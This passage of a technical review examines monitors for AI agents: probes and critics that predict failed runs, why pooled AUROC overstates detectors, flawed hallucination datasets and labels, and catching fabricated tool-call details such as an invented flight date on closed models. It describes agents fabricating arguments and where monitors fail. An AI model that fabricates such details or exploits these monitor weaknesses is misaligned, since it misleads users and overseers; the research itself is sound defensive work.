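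The main risk is aborting a run that would have succeeded. A run has to pass every check, so these wrongful stops can add up. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the share of successful runs that pass all six checks. They call this share recall, although it measures successes kept, not failures caught.

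For each round, they use a statistical lower bound to find a threshold that keeps a given share of successful runs with 95% confidence. They then try 46,656 combinations of these shares on separate tasks and select the one that saves the most tokens while staying two percentage points above the overall target. This lets the software check strictly in rounds where the probe is reliable and leniently, or not at all, in the others.

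The researchers tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. When the target was to keep 90% of successful runs, the method saved 24.7% to 60.2% of the generated tokens, and at a 95% target it saved 13.6% to 45.0%. On average, it kept close to the target share of successful runs, and it always saved more tokens than the best single check. A monitor that used only token probabilities, text length and error messages did worse. For one model in the shop, it saved 9.9% of tokens at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% for the probes.

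A firm guarantee requires more data. If all n successful runs in a fresh test pass the checks, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share of successful runs that pass is 0.05^(1/n). With 114 successful runs, the highest share an operator can guarantee is 97.4%. Guaranteeing 99% takes at least 299 successful runs, however good the probes are.

Ruan and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying saved runs and did not measure the effect on running time. With a 90% target, if 50 of 100 tasks would have succeeded, the agent aborts about five of those 50. The probes predict failure for any reason, perhaps partly by recognising hard tasks, so an abort does not show that the agent invented anything. Aborting also does not undo earlier calls. If the agent has booked a hotel but not yet a flight, the traveller still has the hotel booking.

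### A critic that predicts failure and causes more of it

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that warning an agent or letting it retry can do serious damage, even when the failure predictor is accurate. They trained a small language model as a critic that predicts after each step whether the run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

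The table shows success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention. HotPotQA has questions that require several facts, GAIA has research tasks that use tools, and ALFWorld has household tasks in a text simulation.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
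| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Let f be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it derails. The success rate then changes by

f · r − (1 − f) · d

which is positive only if f > d / (r + d). In a pilot test with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and success rose by 4.7 percentage points in the pilot and by up to 2.8 in the full test. An agent that usually succeeds has few runs to rescue and many to derail.

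Vasudev and colleagues traced the derailed runs to interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it often already had the right answer. Asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately had the answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so Qwen ran a search, which triggered another intervention. Qwen eventually ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

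The paper concludes that the agent's reaction to interruptions matters more than the critic's accuracy. But the critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, it intervened at least three times in 78, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen would have solved. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic, compared with 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.7 increased the agent's success rate to 54%, still below the 57% it achieved alone.

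Better predictions would help, but the gain would be limited. If the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. That works for answering questions, but not for a task like booking a flight, where running it twice would make two bookings.

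Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating f, r and d from a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, and advise against intervening in the first two steps. Operators should measure f, r and d themselves because the published rates are inconsistent. For Qwen, the paper reports 66 rescued and 31 derailed runs across HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which would be a net gain, but it also reports that the success rate fell on both benchmarks.

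These experiments count every failed task equally, so their results don't reflect the benefit of preventing a harmful action. A critic that derails some sound runs may still be worthwhile if it stops a large payment to the wrong account. C_block should include the expected loss from derailing a sound run. Suppose a mistaken block derails a sound run 30% of the time and a finished task is worth 10 on the earlier scale. C_block then rises from 1 to 4, which raises the threshold for a reversible edit from 20% to 50% and the threshold for a payment from 0.5% to about 2%.

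## What the published detection scores do and do not show

Vasudev and colleagues' critic had an AUROC of 0.94, yet in one test it interrupted most of the runs that the agent would have completed alone. AUROC can hide this weakness because it usually compares cases from across a whole dataset. A predictor can score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, or one kind of prompt from another, without detecting the mistake an alarm is meant to catch.

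### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each attempt and uses the task's failure rate as its score, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. Pairing each of the ten failed attempts with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs.

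| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Does the failed run score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 81 | Always |
| First task | First task | 9 | Tie |
| Second task | Second task | 9 | Tie |
| First task | Second task | 1 | Never |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The predictor identifies the harder task but does not predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

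The general formula is

A(pooled) = w · A(within) + (1 − w) · A(cross)

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and the same task. It is 18% in the example, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a dataset with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, w was about 0.07%. Even a perfect ability to tell apart attempts at the same task would then add only about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC.

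In about 80,000 runs of a coding agent on three Llama models, a predictor that used only how often the same model had failed in its other attempts at a task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, as high as those of published failure predictors that read the run itself. However, it needs a record of earlier attempts, which an operator rarely has for a new task. A predictor that used only the task description and the name of the code repository scored about 0.60. On another benchmark, a predictor that used only the designers' difficulty grades and subject labels scored 0.826. Task difficulty could therefore explain most of a high published score, but each detector needs its own test to show whether it does.

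Early in a run, the monitors that the researchers tested had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance. One of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. The researchers' own predictor improved as the Llama runs continued, from a within-task AUROC of 0.54 after five turns to 0.65 after twenty, but it stayed at chance throughout runs by a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model.

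Hidden states did not help much in predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Linear probes on two open models, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513 over the first ten turns, where chance is 0.5. For the second model, the test was sensitive enough that a true value above about 0.55 is unlikely. The same hidden states identified the code repository almost perfectly. Ruan and colleagues' probes, which predicted failure from an agent's first six actions, may therefore have saved tokens largely by detecting tasks that were too hard for the agent.

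Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how accurate a monitor would have to be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget with simulated monitors of varying accuracy. Their baseline was a policy that already favoured tasks with a good chance of success per token. Adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. These thresholds apply to saving computation, and preventing a harmful action can justify a less accurate monitor.

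### What this means for an invented date

Poor forecasts of whether a run will fail do not show that fabrication is undetectable. Failure depends partly on steps the agent has not yet taken, while a fabrication such as an invented flight date is already present when the agent writes the call.

But fabrication detectors could have the same flaw. A probe might give high scores to every date in a biography of an obscure judge, including the correct ones, and low scores to every date in a biography of Einstein. Its pooled AUROC would be good because models fabricate more about obscure people, but the probe would be little use for finding which dates in a biography are wrong.

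For long answers, researchers could test this by comparing invented and correct entities within the same answer, which requires no new text. For tool calls, they could run an agent many times on each request, keep the requests that produce both sound and fabricated calls, and compute the AUROC only over pairs from the same request. Some requests will never produce both. If a traveller gives no date and the agent never asks for one, every booking contains an invented date. The researchers would then need a second version of the conversation, identical except that the traveller names the date.

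Results on short answers are somewhat encouraging, because they show that at least some detectors can distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports within-question AUROCs for three detectors, using questions that a model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. On TyDiQA-GP, these scores were close to the pooled ones for all three. On TruthfulQA, the drop from the pooled score was noticeably larger for one detector than for the other two.

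### Many attempts at one mathematics problem

For reasoning, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite Bulut (2026), *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, as the closest precedent to their own study. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* used a public collection of 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, the probe's AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts. This within-problem prediction was no better than guessing at any of ten points up to the 512th token.

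If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, w is zero and the pooled score does not measure how well a probe separates attempts at the same problem. Lu and colleagues, who scored long reasoning sentence by sentence, seem to have had one trace per question for each model, so their whole-trace score may partly measure question difficulty. Their step score would be easier to check, because many traces contain both sound and faulty sentences. Bulut also points out that Yuan and colleagues did not control for question difficulty in their early prediction, which reached an AUROC of 0.79 from the first reasoning step.

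Bulut did find a little information about individual attempts. After subtracting each problem's average hidden state, a new probe reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at the 32nd token. Probes trained on one problem at a time did much better on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of those three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. A monitor could catch that failure early, but most wrong attempts had no such sign. Bulut also tested only whether probes could predict the final outcome, not whether they could recognise a false sentence once the model had written it.

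### Datasets that give the answer away

Some hallucination datasets supply a correct and a false answer to each question, with the false one written by a language model on instruction. A detector trained on them may learn the style of those false answers instead of a sign of fabrication. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined how much of the reported progress comes from this effect. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few on 11 more models. Their control, a measure of text similarity that uses no hidden states, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the most popular datasets. Their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

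The researchers give most weight to two datasets that they describe as freely generated answers.

| Detector | AUROC on HaluBench | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method from 2023 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variation in hidden states over ten samples | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| MIND | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.54 | 0.54 |
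| Text similarity (control) | 0.77 | – |

The paper concludes that only DRIFT and the 2023 method hold up consistently, each averaging 0.88 on HaluBench across 12 models, and that most established detectors score near chance. It also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one method at 0.78 and another, PRISM, at 0.39.

The HaluBench result is also weaker than it looks. According to the paper's text, the control is at chance on freely generated answers, but in the table it scores 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the datasets with ready-made answers. The surviving probes therefore beat the control, a simple text measure, by about 0.14, rather than beating chance by 0.41. The control is also unclear, because its formula compares the false answer with the correct one, which gives a single number for the pair and does not identify which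 answer is false. Some of the detectors that failed were reimplementations, including a version of MIND trained on labels from a different source.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to classify answers from the text alone. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, where the false answers were written deliberately, but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on the researchers' own dataset, TRIVIA+, both of which have naturally occurring errors. Hallucinations are more common in HaluEval, which raises F1, but not enough to explain the gap.

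This criticism applies to Lee and colleagues' linear probe, which they tested on prewritten replies. It applies much less to the detectors for long answers and tool calls, because those were trained on errors the models made while generating their own answers and tool calls.

### From one dataset to another

Natural errors can also be predictable from their context. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions but in only about half of its other answers. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, therefore built a classifier that labels every business description as hallucinated and every other answer as free of hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading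 detector that uses attention and hidden states, scored 0.733 overall, but 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577 on the three tasks separately.

A linear probe did better, scoring 0.795 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 on each task. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about hallucinations in RAGTruth, contrary to what Hussain and Kantarcioglu concluded. Their probes may have had too little data, since they had only 500 responses and, by their description, trained on 400 of them, while DRIFT uses 49,164 numbers per response.

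The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.514 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, and most scores were again close to 0.5. But the linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, so its score had little room to fall.

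In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) investigated why probes trained on one task often fail on another. They trained a separate linear probe on each of seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, for three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but in most other pairings the probe did much worse than one trained on the dataset being tested. Probes with more similar weights lost less accuracy when swapped (a correlation of 0.59).

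Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how much they differ. The cosine between two probes was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge sets. Lee and colleagues note that two random directions in about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only 0.013. The probes evidently share something, though often too little to be useful.

Even when trained on six datasets, probes did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and a network of 16 specialised probes was no better. But a single probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as probes trained separately on each. An operator can apparently use one probe for several tasks, as long as its training data include each of them.

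A detection threshold does not transfer reliably to unfamiliar tasks. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on such a task. The default threshold accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of the tests. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but it also accepted just 24% of the correct ones.

Other experiments are more positive. The detector in *TriLens* (2026) measures, for each layer, how uncertain the model's next-token prediction would be if the model stopped at that layer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses probes that read only a small selection of the numbers inside Gemma 3 4B. *Grounding Probes* reads an open model's hidden states as it processes text it did not write.

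| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TriLens* | One of four datasets | The other three | 0.85 on average, all above 0.79 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's method, same test | One of four datasets | The other three | 0.68 on average |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | TriviaQA | Biology questions | 0.87 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Biology questions | Two general-knowledge sets | 0.63 and 0.65 |
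| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.84–0.94 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

All of these scores are above chance, so internal detectors do sometimes transfer. The TriLens and Grounding Probes scores need care because HaluEval was one of the datasets for TriLens and supplied every test for Grounding Probes, and its deliberately produced errors are unusually easy to detect. That may be why most of the Grounding Probes did better on HaluEval's questions than on RAGTruth itself. Obeso and colleagues' results on mathematics may be another case of transfer.

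Recent papers also report that detectors transfer poorly to new data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that performance consistently dropped when a detector trained on one subject area was applied to another, across six areas and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither the new detector nor a linear probe transferred reliably to a third dataset after training on two others.

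The cause of these losses is still uncertain because datasets differ in both their kinds of error and their format. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by splitting TruthfulQA in half by question category. The direction from sound to hallucinated answers was largely the same in both halves, and they attribute the differences between datasets to different kinds of hallucination. But the two halves also share a format, so the result fits either explanation. A better test would ask the same questions in several formats.

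For tool calls, it is safest to train a detector on calls from the same agent and tools it will monitor. Transfer is hard to predict even for one method, since the Latent Critic did well on unfamiliar tools with one agent but poorly with another.

### Labels written by other models

Many of these experiments, including those of Obeso and colleagues on long answers and Lu and colleagues on reasoning, use a language model to label hallucinations. A detector can then score well by repeating that model's mistakes.

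Chen and colleagues measured this effect on TRIVIA+, where up to six people labeled each sentence of an answer. A large commercial model's labels matched the human labels in only 74.9% of cases. The researchers then scored several detectors against both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1 with the model's labels | F1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model with three worked examples | 0.929 | 0.692 |
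| Judge model with an optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| Agreement among three samples | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The two judge models gain most, probably because the labeller was the same model with a simpler prompt. The fine-tuned classifier, trained on human labels, gains much less. When the researchers trained it on the model's labels instead and tested it on human ones, its F1 score dropped only from 0.663 to 0.643. Faulty labels therefore affected the scores more in the test set than in the training set. This suggests that cheap model-labelled data can be used for training, provided that people label the test set. The experiment did not cover the setup used for Obeso and colleagues' probes, where one model labels both the training and test data.

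A labeller's accuracy also depends on what it can look up. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human ones on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The labels agreed on 95.3% of the answers, and GPT-5 mini caught almost all the wrong ones. But it rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, typically because they were hedged or incomplete, so a probe trained on its labels might learn to flag cautious answers. The paper warns that this check does not validate its labels for long answers. GPT-5 mini produced those labels without a reference answer or a web search, whereas Obeso and colleagues' labeller searched the web.

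People also disagree with each other. For *FACTUM* (2026), a study of invented citations, two people and a Llama model judged the same 100 cases. On this narrow question, the model agreed with the human labels nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other. The agreement statistic κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 between the model and the human labels and 0.71 between the people.

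Existing human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases from two summary datasets where the original human labels conflicted with language models' verdicts. They judged that the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of these cases from one dataset and 73% from the other. The models' measured accuracy rose when the new labels replaced the old ones. But the reviewers looked only at disputed cases, so any errors the models shared with the original labels remained.

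### Would larger models be easier or harder to monitor?

Most of the experiments on tool calls used models of 1 to 20 billion parameters, and the largest model in the work on long answers had 70 billion. The models behind the strongest commercial agents are probably much larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. Outsiders cannot read those models' hidden states, so they have to extrapolate from the scores published for smaller models.

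The evidence is mixed on whether hallucinations are easier to detect in larger models. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, Azaria and Mitchell's method had an AUROC of 0.656 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.751 on a Llama model with 70 billion, and 0.874 on a Qwen model with 72 billion. On HaluBench, size made little difference, and the method scored 0.891 on a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Yeats and colleagues also found wrong tool calls somewhat easier to detect in larger models.

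Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the opposite when predicting failed runs. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC tended to fall as the models became more capable (rank correlation −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual values are rough because the whole dataset had only about 1,000 usable pairs, or about 60 per model. The predictors also used only the agent's visible behaviour, so hidden states might show a different trend.

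Better models also hallucinate less, which makes a larger share of a detector's alarms false. In RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers to questions and GPT-4 in 4%. If a detector had a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% on both models, 88% of its alarms would be correct for Llama-2-7B but only 24% for GPT-4.

### Checks for a credible evaluation

Several of these checks follow recommendations by Dubanowska, Chen and Esfandyaridoulabi and their colleagues.

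- Test on errors that the agent made by itself, and report each kind of task separately.
- Compare the detector with a plain linear probe and with predictors that see only the request, only the length of the output, or only its text.
- Report the AUROC within the same request or answer next to the pooled one, with the share of pairs that each covers.
- Choose the layer and the threshold on one set of tasks, then test them unchanged on other subjects or tools.
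- Have people label the test set, or at least a random sample of it that includes cases where the detector and the labelling model agree.
- Use only information that a running system would have. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns, largely because a quarter of a run reveals how long the whole run will be.
- Give the recall at a low false positive rate, with its uncertainty, for the model that the operator will use and at the rate at which that model really fabricates.

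## Detecting fabrication without access to the model's hidden states

A model's developer can read its hidden states, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. A company that builds a booking agent on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra cannot, so it has to catch the invented date of 19 March using only what the provider sends back.

### What customers of closed models receive

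Customers always receive the model's text and tool calls, but token probabilities are harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when the model's reasoning is switched off, which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even then, the probabilities may not cover a tool call's arguments, because the field that holds them belongs to the text of a message, and a tool call is a separate item. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of two older models reports that the field came back empty whenever the output had to follow a fixed JSON format.

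Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets customers call Claude with OpenAI's software. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always returns the field for them empty.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns the raw reasoning of its hosted models. OpenAI offers a summary on request, as its *Reasoning models* explains. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar summary, which a different model writes and which current Claude models leave out by default. Customers also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read but must send back unchanged with the next tool result. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models gets the raw reasoning, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

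Detectors based on attention also need access to the model's internals. The Fiedler value and the ICR score both depend on attention weights, which measure how much information each token takes from earlier ones and exist only inside the running model. Llama-3.1-8B computes 32 sets of these weights in each of its 32 layers, or about half a billion weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. An outsider cannot reconstruct them from a closed model's text.

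### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

When a service returns token probabilities, using them adds almost no computation, but they work best on short answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for perplexity on TriviaQA, 0.71 on LongFact and 0.64 on the medical answers of HealthBench. On tool calls, token probabilities performed close to chance in one comparison and beat repeated sampling in another, so operators need to test them on their own agents.

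An operator can also use an open model to compute the probabilities of the closed model's text. This measures how unlikely the text is under the open model, which is not the same as how uncertain the closed model was when it generated the text.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output, so any customer can use it. The main obstacle is cost. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Each sample also repeats the hidden reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI both charge for. OpenAI says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens before a 50-token tool call, checking that call with ten samples uses about 50,000 tokens.

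Customers also have little control over temperature, the setting that determines how much the samples vary. OpenAI has developers remove it whenever reasoning is on. In Anthropic's compatibility layer, newer Claude models reject any temperature below 1, and the layer reduces higher values to 1. If all ten calls contain the same invented Friday, the operator cannot raise the temperature to see whether the day changes.

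### Comparing the answer with the tool's output

A small text classifier can check an answer against the evidence behind it. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* presents HaluGate, a set of three classifiers that run in a router, the software that passes requests from an application to a model. In its main example, a tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

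1. The first classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs a factual check. Poems, opinions and programming help skip the remaining steps.
2. The router collects the tool results as evidence.
3. The second classifier reads the evidence, the question and the answer together and scores each token of the answer. Neighbouring tokens above a threshold of 0.8 form a span, such as "500 meters".
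4. The third classifier decides whether the evidence contradicts each span, supports it or leaves it open. The router drops the spans that the evidence supports.
5. The router adds a warning to the response, blocks it or only logs the result.

The typical delay is 76 milliseconds, and vLLM reports 162 milliseconds for slow cases. Both figures are for short evidence. The third step alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 with 16,000. An agent that has made many calls can easily accumulate that much evidence.

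Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. The token classifier alone has an F1 score of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its alarms are false. The next classifier can remove false alarms but cannot recover hallucinations the first one missed, so the complete system must miss at least as many.

HaluGate would not stop the flight booking, because it checks the model's answer after the tool has run. By then, the airline's confirmation supports the date because it also contains 19 March. An operator could supply the user's messages as evidence and the tool call as the answer, but vLLM built the classifiers for factual prose. If the model bypasses the tool, there is no tool result to check the answer against, so HaluGate can only mark the answer as unverified. It would give the same warning for an invented booking number and a correct fact that the model remembered.

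A judge model can process the whole conversation but takes longer. vLLM estimates two to five seconds and one to three cents per check for GPT-4, and half a second to two seconds for a judge on local hardware. Customers of closed models can run a judge before a tool call is dispatched, as developers can. A small judge trained on labelled tool calls performed nearly as well as the Latent Critic with one of the two agents tested, even though the Critic shared most of the agent's weights.

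### Probing a model that only reads

An operator can also run a closed model's output through an open model, called the observer, and apply a probe to the observer's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* tests this method on answers that should rely only on supplied documents.

The observer receives the documents, the question and the finished response in one text. It processes them in a single pass and writes nothing. The software then averages the hidden states of the n response tokens at a layer near the middle of the model:

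h̄ = (1/n) Σ h(j)

A linear probe uses h̄ to estimate the probability that some part of the response is unsupported. The researchers fitted it to 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, each labelled 1 if human annotators had marked any span as unsupported.

A probe has up to 5,120 weights, so it can memorise that many examples. For the largest observer, a probe with default settings had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on new responses. Compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers before fitting raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894, and a carefully tuned penalty on large weights did slightly better. Averaging over the response beat reading any single token by at least 0.07.

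The table compares the probe with asking the same observer whether any part of the response was unsupported. All scores are for 2,700 test responses.

| Observer (billions of parameters) | AUROC of the probe | AUROC when asked | Time for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.879 | 0.661 | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.884 | 0.66–0.73 | 119 ms |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.888 | 0.418 | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 0.894 | 0.728 | 198 ms |

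The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain information that the observer's verdict does not. But the comparison favours the probe, which had learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the observers had one prompt, no examples and no chance to reason before answering. Llama scored below 0.5, so reversing its verdicts would have raised its score to 0.582, which suggests a badly matched prompt more than missing knowledge. The researchers treat these scores as a lower bound on what prompting could achieve.

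LettuceDetect, the kind of text classifier that inspired HaluGate, is a fairer comparison for the probes because it was also trained on RAGTruth. Its larger version has only 396 million parameters and reached an AUROC of 0.864, which was 0.030 below the best probe (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045). Much of the large gap between probing a model and asking it may therefore come from training. The two detectors make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, raised the AUROC to 0.924.

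### Six generators, two of them closed

Six models, the generators, wrote the test responses, and the scores above pool all six. When each generator is scored separately, the 14-billion-parameter observer's scores are mostly lower than its pooled score.

| Generator | Responses with unsupported content | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
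| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |

The average is 0.857, lower than the 0.894 on the pooled test, where a probe also gains from recognising which generators and tasks produce more errors. The two closed models, for which an outside detector is most needed, have the lowest scores. These two scores are uncertain, since only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained unsupported content.

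All six generators contributed training data, so the researchers also refitted the probe with one generator left out. Scores hardly changed on average, even when the researchers also removed every training example that shared a document with the test data. Results varied enough between generators that the true drop could still be about 0.02, but this is a rough upper bound, not a measurement. All six models date from 2023, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work on text from current models.

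The probe's default alarm threshold of 0.5 is unreliable when errors are rare. At that threshold, its F1 score was 0.763 over all responses but about 0.40 on each of the two GPT models. If it caught 70% of GPT-4's 42 unsupported responses, an F1 score of 0.40 would mean about 29 correct alarms and 75 false ones.

One cause is that the training gave sound and unsupported responses equal total weight. A score of 0.5 then means that the evidence favours neither side. If an agent's error rate is r, the probability P that corresponds to a score s follows from

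P / (1 − P) = s / (1 − s) × r / (1 − r)

For r = 10%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 10%, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to 50%. An operator could use this correction to set a threshold if the scores are well calibrated for balanced data and the agent's errors resemble those in training. Checking the threshold on the agent's own output is safer.

### One model's probe on another model's text

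In 2025, Obeso and colleagues used probes on one model to detect invented names, dates and citations in another model's answers, although the *Grounding Probes* researchers knew of no earlier work that did this. Obeso's team trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then used each probe to score the other models' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes on smaller open models also worked on text by other models.

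Obeso and colleagues' observers had no document to compare the answers with, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, though they also had more adapter weights. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a large model's correct details. This is a problem for customers of closed models, because an open observer that is cheap to run usually has less knowledge than the agent it checks.

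A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. An operator can therefore start with the published labels instead of paying for thousands of new ones. The operator can also freely adapt the observer with LoRA adapters without changing any answers, because the observer doesn't write them.

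### What inside access adds

If a second model can detect most of the same errors, much of the evidence must be in the text and in what the second model knows. A model's weights and the text so far fully determine its hidden states, so running the same text through the same model again reproduces them, apart from small rounding differences. An observer of a closed model therefore lacks its weights and any text that the provider withholds.

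Some errors should be detectable from the conversation alone. For example, a capable judge or observer could see that the traveller never chose 19 March. The agent's hidden states might make this error easier to detect, but they contain no additional facts about what the traveller said.

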